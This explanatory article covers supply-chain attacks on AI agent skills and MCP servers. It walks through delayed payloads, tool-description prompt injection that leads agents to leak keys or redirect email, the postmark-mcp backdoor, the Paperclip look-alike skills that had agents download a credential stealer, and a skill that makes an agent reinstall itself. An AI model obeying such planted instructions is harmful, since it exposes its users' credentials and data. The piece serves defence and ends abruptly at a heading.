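# Sleeper skills: agent extensions that turn harmful after they are published

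## Agent skills and the gap between review and use

An agent skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads to do a particular task. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open files, run commands and use other programs on a person's behalf. The model's training may already cover PDF files well, but a skill can add a tested procedure and a ready-made script for filling in a PDF form. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and published it as an open standard that December. *skills*, an installer for these folders from the US software company Vercel, now supports more than seventy agents from different makers.

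Many users install skills written by strangers from a registry, a public site that lists skills. A program, or less often a person, checks the skill there. A sleeper skill is an agent extension that is harmless, or seems harmless, when it is published and causes harm later. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, a family of skills that was clean in a registry on July 5, 2026 had instructions for stealing credentials in it from July 11 onward. Sleeper skills differ from language models trained to misbehave on a trigger because the fault is in the extension, not the model.

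### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

The only file that Agent Skills' *Specification* requires in a skill is SKILL.md. It starts with a header that gives a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, followed by instructions in any format. The header can also state a licence, technical requirements and, in an experimental field called allowed-tools, the tools that the agent may use without asking the user. The author can add scripts, documentation, templates, images, data or any other file to the skill.

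The agent reads a skill in stages. At start-up it loads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens apiece (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a request matches a description, the agent opens the body of SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens secondary files last, and only if the task requires them. In Anthropic's PDF skill, the guidance on forms is in a separate file, forms.md, which Claude opens when there is a form to fill in. If a user only extracts text from PDFs, Claude may never open that file. Anthropic calls this method progressive disclosure. It is meant to save space, since everything the agent loads takes up part of the limited amount of text the model can work with.

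Scripts are even less visible to the model. Anthropic's *Why use Skills* explains that Claude runs a bundled script and receives only its output, without the code entering its context. The model therefore has no reason to notice that a script does something odd unless it opens the file for some other purpose. There are good engineering reasons for all this, but it makes a skill harder to judge by using it, because ten successful uses give no evidence about files the skill did not need during those uses.

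### Whose permissions a skill uses

An agent follows a skill's instructions with whatever access the agent already has. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for company administrators, rates scripts bundled with skills a high concern because they "run with full environment access". The extent of that access depends on where the agent runs. In October 2025, Anthropic's documentation described a container for skills with no internet access and no way to install new packages. OpenClaw, by contrast, is an agent with access to its user's own machine. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) warns that a compromise can reach essentially the whole system unless the user actively confines OpenClaw.

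A skill's author can also remove some permission prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, the tools named in a skill's allowed-tools field run without a permission prompt during the turn in which the user or Claude invokes the skill. The approval ends with the user's next message. However, it applies even to a skill in a project folder that the user has never marked as trusted, and the documentation advises reading the field before running Claude Code in somebody else's repository. Despite the field's name, the agent can still call every other tool, subject to the usual permission settings.

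### MCP servers and two kinds of registry

Agent extensions include skills and MCP servers. An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools to an agent through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. A skill is mostly text that explains how to do a job, while an MCP server does part of the job itself, such as sending an email or querying a database, and returns the result. People often use the two together. Anthropic's enterprise guide rates any reference to an MCP tool in a skill as a high concern, because it lets the agent reach beyond the skill's own folder. A check of the skill does not cover the server. Anthropic's scanner for enterprise customers, described in *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, examines neither MCP servers nor skills shared through them.

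Registries differ in whether they store the skills they list. ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, stores packages. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, each publication creates a new numbered version, the registry keeps earlier versions for comparison, and a movable tag called "latest" points to one version. To change a skill, an author has to publish a new version, which gives the registry a chance to review it. Vercel's skills.sh is an index. According to Vercel's *About skills.sh*, each listing shows the skill's source repository (the online folder where its author keeps the code), and the installer fetches the files from there. If the author changes the repository, the next person to install the skill gets different files under the same listing.

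### One skill from publication to update

A hypothetical skill called minutes-helper turns rough meeting notes into tidy minutes. SKILL.md sets out the steps. A second file holds the house style, a small script converts dates using a free software library, and a link leads to a web page of public holidays, so that no deadline falls on one. The skill's author is honest throughout. On Monday she publishes version 1.0.0 on a registry that stores packages, and a scanner reads the files and finds nothing wrong.

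On Tuesday, before anyone has installed the skill, she corrects a mistake and publishes version 1.0.1. The "latest" tag moves to the new version, so a user who read Monday's verdict gets Tuesday's files. ClawHub also checks new releases, so the old verdict may soon be replaced. On an index, she would only have had to change the repository, and the audit on the listing would still describe Monday's files until the auditor checked the skill again.

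A user installs the skill on Wednesday. Its files are now on the user's disk, but the date library may not be. If the script names the library without a version, the program that runs the script can download the newest version each time. *Agent Skills Threat Model*, by the security vendor SafeDep, describes an attack in which the code that runs is "determined at runtime, not at review time". An innocent-looking script depends on a library the attacker controls. The attacker publishes the harmful library only after the review, so the reviewer finds nothing, and later runs of the skill use it.

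Even the copy on disk can change while someone is using it. Claude Code watches its skill folders and applies edits to a SKILL.md within the running session. It also downloads the skills a user has enabled in a claude.ai account, checks them for changes about every ten minutes during active work, and applies any updates without a restart. Someone who got minutes-helper that way could call it twice, an hour apart, and have the agent follow different instructions each time.

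When the user asks for minutes on Thursday, the agent opens the holiday page, which its owner may have rewritten since Monday. The page's text enters the model's context next to the skill's own instructions. Anthropic's overview warns that a fetched page may contain malicious instructions, and that a change in an outside dependency can compromise even a trustworthy skill. The script also has a branch for meetings around New Year that nobody tested on Monday. That branch will run for the first time in January, with the file unchanged since the review.

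When the work is done, the agent saves a note that this team likes its minutes in the past tense. If the note goes into a file of standing instructions, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, the agent will load it in later sessions, including ones unrelated to meetings. Deleting minutes-helper removes the skill's folder but not the note.

ClawHub's and Vercel's installers each have a command that updates every installed skill, replacing files the user may have read with files the user has not. Through Anthropic's API, skills can change without an update command. A request that doesn't name a version gets the latest one, so an upload by anyone in the same workspace immediately changes what running agents use. Anthropic tells administrators to pin each skill to a specific version, treat every update as a new deployment that needs a full security review, and verify at deployment that the files match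 a checksum of the ones they reviewed.

The review-to-use gap is the time between checking a skill and using it, during which the skill or what it depends on can change. Here, it runs from Monday's check to any of these later moments. Programmers call the same weakness in other software "time of check to time of use". The gap is unusually wide for skills because so much of what determines the agent's behaviour is outside the checked files.

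### Four places where the harm can wait

For the developer of minutes-helper, these changes are ordinary maintenance, but an attacker can use any of them to keep the payload (the code or instruction that does the harm) away from the reviewer. The attacker can put it in a later version, in outside content, behind a trigger that has not yet fired (a date, a machine name, a certain request from the user), or in the agent's stored memory. The table shows which bytes change in each case. Its last column covers pinning, which fixes an installed extension to one exact version, identified by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents.

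| Where the harm waits | Bytes that change after the check | Bytes that stay the same | Does pinning the skill help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later version | The skill's own files: SKILL.md, a secondary file or a script | Often the name and the listing | Yes, until someone accepts the new version |
| Outside content | A web page, a remote configuration file or a software library | Every file in the skill | No, the hash still matches |
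| An unfired trigger | None in the skill; the date, the machine or the request is different | Every file in the skill | No, the payload was there from the start |
| The agent's stored memory | The agent's notes or its file of standing instructions | Usually every file in the skill | No, the payload now sits outside the skill |

An attacker who adds the payload in a later version can collect installs and a good reputation before there is anything to detect. The attacker need not be the original author, since SafeDep's list of threats includes the takeover of a popular skill's repository. If the skill fetches outside content, the payload never has to be in the skill at all. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, a catalogue of nineteen attack routes, notes that what a skill fetches can change after installation. A library without a fixed version can also change, but the defender can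 address this by pinning the library as well as the skill.

The unfired trigger is the only one of the four in which the complete payload is present at review, so a careful enough reviewer could find it. Staged loading helps the attacker here because an instruction in a secondary file can go unread by the agent until a rare request calls for that file, without any check for a date or machine name.

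In attacks that use an agent's stored memory, the skill only delivers the payload. SafeDep and ramimac.me both list skills that write into an agent's standing instructions. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills on the ClawHub registry, classified 49 as likely malicious, including one that plants an attacker's content in the agent's memory. A single example shows that somebody has tried the method, but it is poor evidence of how common the method is.

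Attackers can also combine these. The only risky addition in a new version may be a link, and the linked page may become malicious a month later. The table then has to be applied twice, once to the skill's files and once to the page.

### Three kinds of check

A static check examines a skill's files without running them, using fixed rules or a language model. ClawScan, one of the scanners on ClawHub, works this way and "does not execute the skill", according to an audit page on ClawHub.

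A re-scan repeats the check on skills that are already public, usually on all of them at once. It can catch files that have changed since the first check and apply newer rules to old files.

A behavioural review is based on what a skill does when an agent runs it in a sandbox, an isolated machine or container where it cannot harm real data. Zenity (2026), which offers such reviews, presents them as a way to expose skills that static checks miss.

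A static check can detect that a skill depends on a web page, but it cannot read what the page's owner will write there later. Snyk's *npx-skills* (2026), a security firm's audit of one skill on skills.sh dated April 8, rates the skill medium risk because it relies on outside material that can steer the agent. The warning is fair, but many useful skills would probably receive it too, and it doesn't show which of them will become harmful. Anthropic's enterprise scanner covers later versions better because it examines each new one. However, it doesn't scan skills that an organisation had before turning it on, and uploading unchanged files again returns the same result, presumably even if a page they link to has changed. A behavioural review would fetch that page and observe what the agent does with it, but it would cover only the page's content at the time of the test and the triggers that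 happened to fire.

The registries are open about these limits. Vercel's *Documentation* states that the company cannot guarantee the safety of every skill it lists. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* reports that three outside firms audit the skills. The site hides skills flagged as malicious from its rankings and search results, but it removes a skill from the directory only if it fails every partner audit. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* tells users to "install only content you understand and trust". Anthropic strongly recommends that people use only skills they wrote themselves or got from Anthropic, and that they thoroughly audit every bundled file, including images, in any other skill.

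Vercel only encourages people to review a skill's SKILL.md before they install it. That isn't enough, because agents can also load a skill's secondary files, and those can contain harmful instructions too. Anthropic's advice to audit the whole skill is sounder, but it is a lot to ask of someone who wants help with meeting minutes, and they would have to repeat the audit after every update.

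## postmark-mcp: an email connector that turned after a run of clean releases

On September 15, 2025, a developer published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. It was an MCP server that let an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial email delivery service. Two days later he released version 1.0.16, which added one line of code. That line made the tool send a blind copy of every email to an address belonging to the developer.

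The security company Koi, which reported the change, describes versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 as working flawlessly. They worked because the developer had copied the code from Postmark's own public repository. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* compares 1.0.15 with 1.0.18, the last release, and finds that the blind copy is the only notable difference in the code. An agent was unlikely to notice it, because the success message returned after each email gave the recipient, the subject and a message number but omitted the extra recipient.

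The developer did not reply when Koi contacted him, but he deleted the package. According to Snyk, it was gone from npm by September 25. Deletion only prevents new installs, so copies already on people's machines kept working and kept blind-copying emails. On September 26, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in an open database of software flaws and malicious packages, publicly listed 1.0.16 as the version that turned harmful. A team that relied on that database would have learned of the problem nine days after that version's release.

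### How far the figures can be trusted

Koi calls its estimate of the damage a "guestimate". The only counted figure in it is 1,500 downloads a week. Koi assumes that "maybe 20%" of these were in active use and that each one was a separate organisation, which gives about 300 organisations. It also assumes that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily.

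The Hacker News (2025) reports that the package was downloaded 1,643 times in the roughly ten days it was available. Some of those downloads were of clean versions, and one organisation can download a package many times, so the estimate of 300 organisations could easily be too high. Postmark confirms the version number and the method in its statement but gives no figures for downloads or victims.

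By Snyk's dates, the 15 versions over which Postmark says the attacker "built trust" came out within about two days. That left little time to establish a track record, unlike the tools Koi describes, which stay legitimate for months before they turn. Users were probably relying on Postmark's name and the quality of its code, both of which the developer had taken.

### An approval given to a name

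A careful programmer who read every line of version 1.0.15 would have been right to approve it. But most people would record that approval under the package name, "postmark-mcp", without a version number. If the agent's settings also left out the version, the agent could load 1.0.16 under the same name the next time it started.

Checking whether Postmark had published the package would have exposed it on its first day, before it contained a payload. Postmark had never put its MCP server on npm, and it tells customers to avoid any package that its official documentation does not list. Checking the publisher works against an impostor, but not when the genuine maintainer turns malicious or somebody takes over the maintainer's account.

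Five months earlier, *MCP Security Notification* (2025), by the agent security company Invariant Labs, had described the same fault in tool descriptions. An MCP server sends the agent a description of each of its tools. The model reads the full description, while the user often sees only a simplified version. Invariant Labs built a tool that it claimed was for adding two numbers, and hid instructions in the tool's description. The agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, then read a settings file and a private login key and passed them to the tool. Cursor asked the user to confirm, but the dialog did not show the full input.

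In a second experiment, the adding tool's description included instructions for using a different, trusted tool to send email. The agent sent every message to the attacker, even when the user named another recipient. The result resembles postmark-mcp, except that the email tool itself was not malicious.

Both experiments used descriptions that were malicious from the start. MCP's design also allows the delayed form, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull". Whoever runs the server supplies the descriptions and can rewrite them after the user has approved the tool. Invariant Labs recommends that the agent's software store a hash of each description and check it before running the tool. Ten days later it released a scanner that does this, announced in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025). Checking the description's hash would not have detected the change in postmark-mcp, because the new line was in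 the code behind the tool. Snyk recommends MCP-Scan in its article on the case, but only as a precaution, and acknowledges that this attack used a code backdoor.

### Cursor's approve-once flaw

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) describe a similar weakness in Cursor's approval step in *CVE-2025-54136* (the title is the flaw's number in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities). A Cursor project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers, each with a name, a command that starts it and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once and tied the approval to the entry's name. If the command changed later, Cursor ran the new one without asking.

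The researchers, from the security company Check Point, demonstrated this with a harmless command that a user approved. They then replaced it with one that gave them remote access to the user's machine, and Cursor ran the replacement every time the user opened the project. This was a demonstration, not an attack found in the wild, and it required permission to edit the shared repository or the file on the victim's machine. That requirement helps explain why the severity score in OpenCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) is no higher than 7.2 out of 10.

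Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) lists versions 1.2.4 and below as affected. Cursor's release notes did not mention the flaw, so Check Point tested the new version itself. Cursor now prompts the user to accept or reject any change to an entry, even an added space, before it takes effect.

The fix ties approval to the text of the entry, which is an improvement but would not have stopped postmark-mcp. If an entry tells Cursor to start the newest version of postmark-mcp, its text is the same before and after September 17, so Cursor would not ask for approval again. To catch that change, the approval also has to cover the files that the command fetches.

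### One update, step by step

Pinning an extension by hash ties the approval to specific files. Suppose a team had installed postmark-mcp 1.0.15 with an installer that keeps a lockfile, a file that records each extension's source and the hash of its contents. The team stores the lockfile with its own code so everyone works from the same record.

The developer now publishes 1.0.16. Nothing changes on the team's machines, because the installer accepts only files that match the recorded hash. Some days later, a team member asks for updates. The installer downloads the new files without activating them, computes their hash and finds that it differs from the one in the lockfile. It does not rely on the version number, which is only a label. (The package description that Snyk printed for 1.0.18 still has the number 1.0.14 in it.)

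Next, the installer shows which lines changed. The one that matters here puts an unfamiliar address in the blind-copy field of an email tool. The team member can ask why the address is there without understanding the rest of the program. Comparing the two versions would have shown a person this line, even if Koi, which sells monitoring of this kind, is right in claiming that no traditional security tool would have flagged the change.

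Finally, the installer asks whether to accept the update. If the team member refuses, the lockfile is unchanged and the agent keeps using 1.0.15. If she accepts, the installer records the new hash, and her colleagues get exactly the files she approved. The display of changes is the most useful part, because without it she would know only that something was different, which is true of every update.

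### What skill installers supported in 2026

Vercel's installer has some of these mechanisms. According to the Skills CLI documentation, the project lockfile records a hash for each skill, computed from the paths and contents of all its files, so changing any file, including a script, changes the hash. For skills installed across all of a user's projects, the installer records a similar hash that GitHub computes for the whole folder.

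The update command uses that fingerprint mainly to check for a newer version. It compares the stored value with the current one on GitHub, asks the user to confirm, fetches the latest files and replaces the stored value. In the Skills CLI documentation's example, the prompt shows the skill's name and source but not what changed, and the default answer is yes. Vercel lists no installer option for pinning a skill or installing strictly from the lockfile.

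In April, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of gh skill, a command for finding, installing and publishing skills. A user can pin a skill to a release tag or to a commit, which identifies one exact state of a repository. Skill authors can also make their releases immutable, so that not even a repository administrator can alter them. GitHub says users who pin to such a release are "fully protected" if an attacker takes over the repository. Pinning does protect them from changes to the release, but not from a payload already in it or from web pages that the skill links to. GitHub says it does not verify skills, and it recommends inspecting them with a preview command before installation.

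GitHub's *gh skill update* explains that the command compares the hash stored in the header of SKILL.md with the remote repository. This detects a change by the author but would not, by itself, detect that another program had edited the installed copy and left the header alone.

Smaller installers fill some of these gaps:

- ski checks each skill against its lockfile before writing it to disk, and its update command lets the user review what changed. This is the closest match to the procedure above.
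- gskill can install exactly what its lockfile records, recompute the hashes of installed skills, and make an automated build fail if the files have drifted.
- skiletto can restore a skill that has drifted to its locked version.
- Rosie, the installer described in Astro's *lockfile*, records a commit for each skill it takes from a repository and marks every entry as either "pin" or "auto", so a team can see at a glance which ones are free to move.

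Claude Code users can install skills and other extensions in bundles called plugins, and the marketplace that lists a plugin can pin it to a fixed version. Anthropic screens the third-party plugins in its community marketplace and pins each one to a specific commit. In marketplaces generally, a plugin's author can instead set a version label, and users then receive an update only when the label changes, according to Anthropic. This prevents accidental updates, but a malicious author can change the label. *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace* (2026), a post on ice-ice-bear's personal blog, reports that automatic updates are on by default for Anthropic's official marketplaces and off for third-party ones. That seems sensible, since it delays updates from less familiar publishers.

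### What pinning costs

A pinned skill misses good updates as well as bad ones. The gh skill command skips pinned skills and displays a notice, so a user who ignores the notice misses security fixes too. Pinning can also preserve an attack. A team that first installed postmark-mcp on September 18 and pinned it would have kept the malicious version even after the developer deleted the package.

One compromise is to wait before installing each new version. The malicious release was gone from npm about eight days after it came out, so a team that waited two weeks would have avoided it. But this only works if somebody else installs the version sooner and notices the problem, and it delays urgent fixes by two weeks unless the team makes exceptions.

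Since the fix, Cursor has required approval for an added space in the same way as for a new command. Most changes to an extension are harmless, and people who approve dozens of harmless changes will probably stop reading them. Showing the changed lines helps when there is only one, as with postmark-mcp, but much less when an author has rewritten half of a long skill. It would make sense to require approval only for changes that add a network address, a command or a permission. Koi sells a gateway that is selective in a similar way, requiring approval for packages that involve sensitive operations such as email or database access. But a filter like that has to recognise the dangerous change, so it has some of the same uncertainty as scanning.

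Digital signatures take less effort for the user, since software can check them without a prompt. A signature proves that the holder of a particular key published a version and that nobody has altered it since, but it proves nothing about what the version does. By Koi's account, the developer of postmark-mcp was a software engineer who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. He could have put a valid signature on 1.0.16 just as he could on 1.0.15. A rule that accepted only Postmark's signature would have blocked the package from the start, but users would have had to know whose signature to expect, and Postmark had no npm release of its own for them to compare.

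## The Paperclip look-alike skills on skills.sh, July 2026

Ten months after postmark-mcp, another attacker copied a real product and later made the copy harmful, this time on a skills registry. The product was Paperclip, an open-source app for managing a team of AI agents, which comes with skills containing instructions for agents on how to use it. The attacker cloned the whole project, and skills.sh listed the cloned skills while they were still harmless. Zenity Labs found them on August 1, 2026, while testing a large batch of skills for a conference talk.

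### From a clean copy to credential theft

On July 2, the attacker, using the GitHub account karli-paperclip, registered a domain that misspelled Paperclip's name and created a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai. The genuine organisation is paperclipai. By July 4, the getpaperclipai page carried the genuine project's name, description and installation command.

Installs first appeared on skills.sh on July 5, when one skill had 2,264 installs. At that point the skill files were unchanged copies of Paperclip's own. One listing, skills.sh's *paperclip-board* (2026), gives July 2 as the date that skill was first seen, so the files may have been clean for nine days instead of six.

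On July 6, the attacker altered the copy of Paperclip's server program that sat in the same repository as the skills. Anyone who ran the altered server and used certain ordinary functions would also fetch and run a program from the attacker's domain. The skill documents were still clean, so a reviewer who read only the skill folders that day would have found nothing wrong.

The skills themselves could first do damage on July 11, when the attacker put identical copies of a setup file containing the harmful instructions in seven places in the repository. On the same day, the skills reached number 8 on the registry's list of trending skills.

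The attacker then used a second false organisation to imitate Browser Use, a tool agents use to operate a web browser. It offered a skill that had agents install a package from PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. The package, published on July 13, contained a credential stealer. The attacker published a second malicious package, paperclip-ai, on July 20. On July 30, a further change made the copied Paperclip fetch the attacker's program during installation, without an agent having to follow an instruction.

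Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories on August 2, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

### A setup file for people who did not have Paperclip yet

The main skill files described legitimate tasks, such as planning work or creating a new agent. The harmful step was in the setup file. Agents load a skill's files in stages, so an agent would open the setup file only when it had to install or start Paperclip. Several skills referred the agent to the main paperclip skill, which referred it to the setup file. A user could therefore read the planning skill's entire SKILL.md without seeing the harmful instruction.

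This was not a rare condition. Someone who has just installed a Paperclip skill may well not have Paperclip itself, and would naturally ask the agent to set it up. A user who already had the real Paperclip running was less likely to send the agent to that file.

The setup file described the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned the agent against the genuine package on npm. The warning was also in the SKILL.md of paperclip-board, where a reviewer could have seen it. It contradicted the getpaperclipai page of July 4, which recommended the command that the skill now ruled out. The contradiction was a good reason to look further, although few people would have thought to compare the skill with the page.

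An agent that followed the setup steps downloaded a program from the attacker's server, ran it and deleted it. The program checked 127 locations on a Mac or Linux machine and 108 on a Windows machine. It looked for login keys for remote machines, credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts, database passwords, and the project files where developers often keep secret keys. It also collected configuration files for AI coding tools and tokens for publishing packages on npm and PyPI. With a publishing token, a thief could release a malicious version of the victim's software.

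The stealing program stayed on the attacker's server, so the campaign combined an update to the skills with outside content. Comparing the July 5 and July 11 files would have shown the new download step, but not what it downloaded.

### What 1.7 million installs measures

By August 2, the look-alike skills had more than 1.7 million combined installs. Zenity Labs warns that this figure adds up installs across related skills and is not a count of users, and it does not know how many victims there were.

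An earlier snapshot suggests that adding up the installs of each skill counts many installs more than once. On July 17, the *getpaperclipai/paperclip* page on Claude Code Marketplaces, an independent directory, listed 372,000 installs across the repository's 21 skills. Six skills had between 58,400 and 58,600 each, and the other fifteen had 1,400 each. The six counts are so similar that people probably installed those skills together most of the time, with each install raising all six counters. If so, the 372,000 represents about 60,000 separate installs, and the 1.7 million represents a little under 300,000, which is roughly what individual skills showed by August.

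Even 300,000 would be a count of installs, not people. According to skills.sh's *Privacy*, the installer reports each install with a short fingerprint derived partly from the network address. The site uses the fingerprint to drop repeats within the same hour, then discards it. A company server that reinstalls a skill every morning could therefore add to the count each day. Users can also turn the reporting off, so some installs go uncounted. ClawHub's figure is closer to a number of people, since OpenClaw defines it as the number of unique users who have reported at least one install of a skill.

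The look-alikes' install counts were oddly high compared with those of the genuine project. On July 10, Claude Code Marketplaces showed between 1,800 and 3,600 installs for several leading skills from the genuine Paperclip repository. A day later, the top look-alike skill had 7,800 on a list that covers only 24 hours. In May, skills.sh's *design guide* (2026) listed the genuine version of one skill with 168 installs after more than two months, although its repository had 65,100 stars (bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like). On July 21, the look-alike paperclip-board had 130,500 installs and three stars.

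It is hard to see why so many people would find the copy and so few the original. The attacker may have inflated the counters, or automated systems may have installed the skills repeatedly, but Zenity Labs claims neither. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* (2026) reports that, in an earlier case, the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly artificially boosted the popularity of a backdoored demonstration skill for OpenClaw, and many users then downloaded it.

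An install could also lead to theft only if the agent then opened the setup file and carried out its steps, or if the user ran the attacker's copy of Paperclip. The 1.7 million figure is therefore poor evidence of how many people the listing harmed, though it is good evidence that the listing was prominent.

### Did the attacker wait for downloads?

According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, the attackers "waited for the downloads to pile up" before turning the skills against their users. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* also says the skills changed after they had gathered a solid download count. Zenity Labs says only that the listings could begin to collect installs and reputation before the content became malicious.

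| Date | Installs of one skill | Installs across the family | Skill files |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 5 | 2,264 | Not reported | Clean |
| July 11 | 7,800 in 24 hours | 46,600 in 24 hours, six skills | Altered that day |
| July 17 | About 58,500 | 372,000 | Harmful |
| July 21 | 130,500 | Not reported | Harmful |
| August 1–2 | Nearly 300,000 | More than 1.7 million | Harmful until removal |

The dates support the cautious version. Even if every install in the July 17 snapshot came before the July 11 change, the most generous assumption for the press account, almost four fifths of the 1.7 million installs came after it. The real share is probably higher. At the July 11 rate, the next six days would account for about 47,000 of the snapshot's 58,500 installs per skill, leaving some 12,000 for the clean period, or about 4 per cent of the final count. This estimate is rough because it assumes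 a steady rate and an up-to-date directory. However, if paperclip-board's counter ended near 300,000 like the others, the registry's own figure for July 21 shows that more than half of that skill's installs came after that date.

The attacker does not seem to have been especially patient either. Malicious code was in the repository by July 6, a day after the first installs appeared. The dates don't show whether the attacker deliberately waited until July 11 or had not finished the skills' instructions before then.

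Early installs were also of limited direct use to the attacker, because a skill already on someone's disk stays clean until that person updates it. But they could raise the listing's rank, so that new users saw it and received the altered files on their first install. Pinning would have protected someone who installed the skill on July 5, but not someone who first installed it on July 12.

For those later arrivals, checking the publisher was the better defence, as it was with postmark-mcp. The registry's listing for paperclip-board included the line "Originally from paperclipai/paperclip", which showed that the skill was a copy, but a hurried reader could easily have taken it for a sign of authenticity. A plain warning that another organisation had published the original would have been more useful.

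### Two hours on PyPI, three weeks on skills.sh

Defenders found the attacker's first PyPI package, browser-use-headless, in under two hours. Amazon Inspector, Amazon's automated scanning service, and the researcher Kamil Mańkowski reported it. Mańkowski also reported paperclip-ai within an hour of its release. The altered skills, by contrast, were on skills.sh for three weeks before Zenity Labs noticed them.

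Part of the explanation is that browser-use-headless contained more to find than the look-alike skills did. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-10484* (2026), it contained the complete stealer: a list of secret files, the code to read them and the address to send them to. About 90 blank lines separated the stealer from the legitimate code, which might hide it from a person scrolling through the file but not from a program. The look-alike skills contained only installation steps, one of which was a download, and legitimate installation guides often include downloads.

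Snyk's audit of a genuine Paperclip skill, skills.sh's *release* (2026), rates it medium risk for fetching and running outside packages, so users could not have relied on a warning about outside downloads to distinguish the copy from the original. Zenity Labs does not report what the registry's auditors had concluded about the look-alikes.

The registries also differ in how they handle authors' changes. Each new release on PyPI is a new upload, which scanners can examine as it arrives. This mattered with paperclip-ai because its public source code was a harmless decoy. The attacker had prepared a different file by hand, containing the stealer, and uploaded it to PyPI, where scanners could examine it.

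skills.sh, as an index, had no comparable upload to examine on July 11. The change took place on GitHub, and the registry's audit partners, which skills.sh names as Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk, would have had to read the repository again to see it. They may not do so often. The audit of the genuine release skill dated from March 19 and was still on display on June 10, twelve weeks later. One page cannot establish the usual interval, but an interval of that length would have covered the whole campaign.

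Package registries also had more people watching for this kind of attack. On July 7, OSV's *MAL-2026-6947* (2026) recorded a malicious npm package that posed as a Paperclip add-on, from what appears to be a separate campaign. The database entry of July 13 was more useful because it listed the attacker's domain, which had been in the altered setup files since July 11. Searching for that domain in the repositories behind skills.sh could have exposed the skills 19 days before Zenity Labs found them. This looks like the easiest opportunity that was missed, since it only required checking the files against a public list, without judging whether an instruction was suspicious.

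Zenity Labs may also have had early evidence. The appendix to its report lists observations of the attacker's server dated between July 16 and July 21. The report does not explain these dates, but if the observations came from Zenity's own test runs of the skills, the results existed for more than a week before anyone acted on them.

This comparison of registries rests on only one attacker's two packages and one family of skills, and any such comparison omits malicious packages that nobody has found. Both packages were detected quickly on PyPI, but Zenity Labs found recorded downloads of them until July 26. It does not say whether these were victims, researchers or automated copies. The attacker had also put paperclip-ai on GitHub, so the skills still had a working source for the same malware after the PyPI reports. A version of the skills observed on July 30 led agents to install it from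 there.

### What removal left behind

As with postmark-mcp, the removal on August 2 stopped new installs but left the copies already on people's machines. Other sites had also copied the listings. *Getpaperclipai Skills*, a page on the directory mcpservers.org, listed six of the skills by July 12, and Vibe Index's *getpaperclipai/paperclip* listed 21 by July 29. An entry that only links to a deleted repository is now useless, but an agent can still load a stored copy of the instructions. Zenity Labs warns that such copies may remain in other repositories, including those of developers who added the skills to their own projects.

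To find a look-alike, the user has to check where each skill came from, because the look-alikes had the same names as the genuine skills. If the installer kept a lockfile, that file records each skill's source. Zenity Labs advises looking for two sources, getpaperclipai/paperclip and browser-use-headless/browser-use-headless-skill, and for three package releases: browser-use-headless 0.1.4, paperclip-ai 0.1.0 and paperclip-ai 0.1.1.

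The next step is to find out whether the malware ran. Records of outgoing network traffic may show requests to the attacker's servers, and an upload to them is the most serious sign. Searches need to cover both server names, because part of the malware switched to a second one on July 30. The stealing program can be missing from the disk even if it ran, because the attack deleted it after use. But some variants left small marker files to avoid running twice, and Zenity Labs lists these files.

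If the malware ran, Zenity Labs recommends treating both the agent and its machine as compromised. A user who only installed the skill should investigate the exposure and, unless they can rule out that the malware ran, replace every credential the agent could reach. This means cancelling each old credential at the service that issued it, preferably from a different machine, because deleting it from the disk doesn't disable the attacker's copy.

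OSV's entry for browser-use-headless says that the attacker quickly checked whether stolen credentials worked, and Hacktron's *paperclip-ai @0.1.1* (2026) reproduces the same finding for the second package. If the attacker also did this with credentials stolen through the skills, a key stolen on July 12 had been in use or ready for use for three weeks when the listings came down.

Deleting a malicious skill's folder may not always remove the skill. The Next Web describes another skill from Zenity's research that had the agent rewrite its own standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it. Anyone cleaning up after a malicious skill should read those instructions before restarting the agent.

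## The brand-landingpage skill: an unchanged package with a changed link

The Paperclip attacker had to edit the skills to make them harmful, so anyone who compared the files from July 5 and July 11 could have seen the edit. On June 22, 2026, the security company AIR published a demonstration showing that a skill can turn harmful without any change to its files. The skill, brand-landingpage, interviews a user about a brand and then builds a promotional web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google. It directed the agent to setup instructions for Stitch at an outside address that AIR controlled.

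At first the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script, according to The Hacker News (2026). The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a real attacker could have used the same access to read files or reach a company's internal systems. The skill gained its reputation from its inclusion in a GitHub repository with about 36,000 stars and from an Instagram advertisement. AIR reports that scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those used by skills.sh, all marked the skill safe.

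### What an outsider could verify

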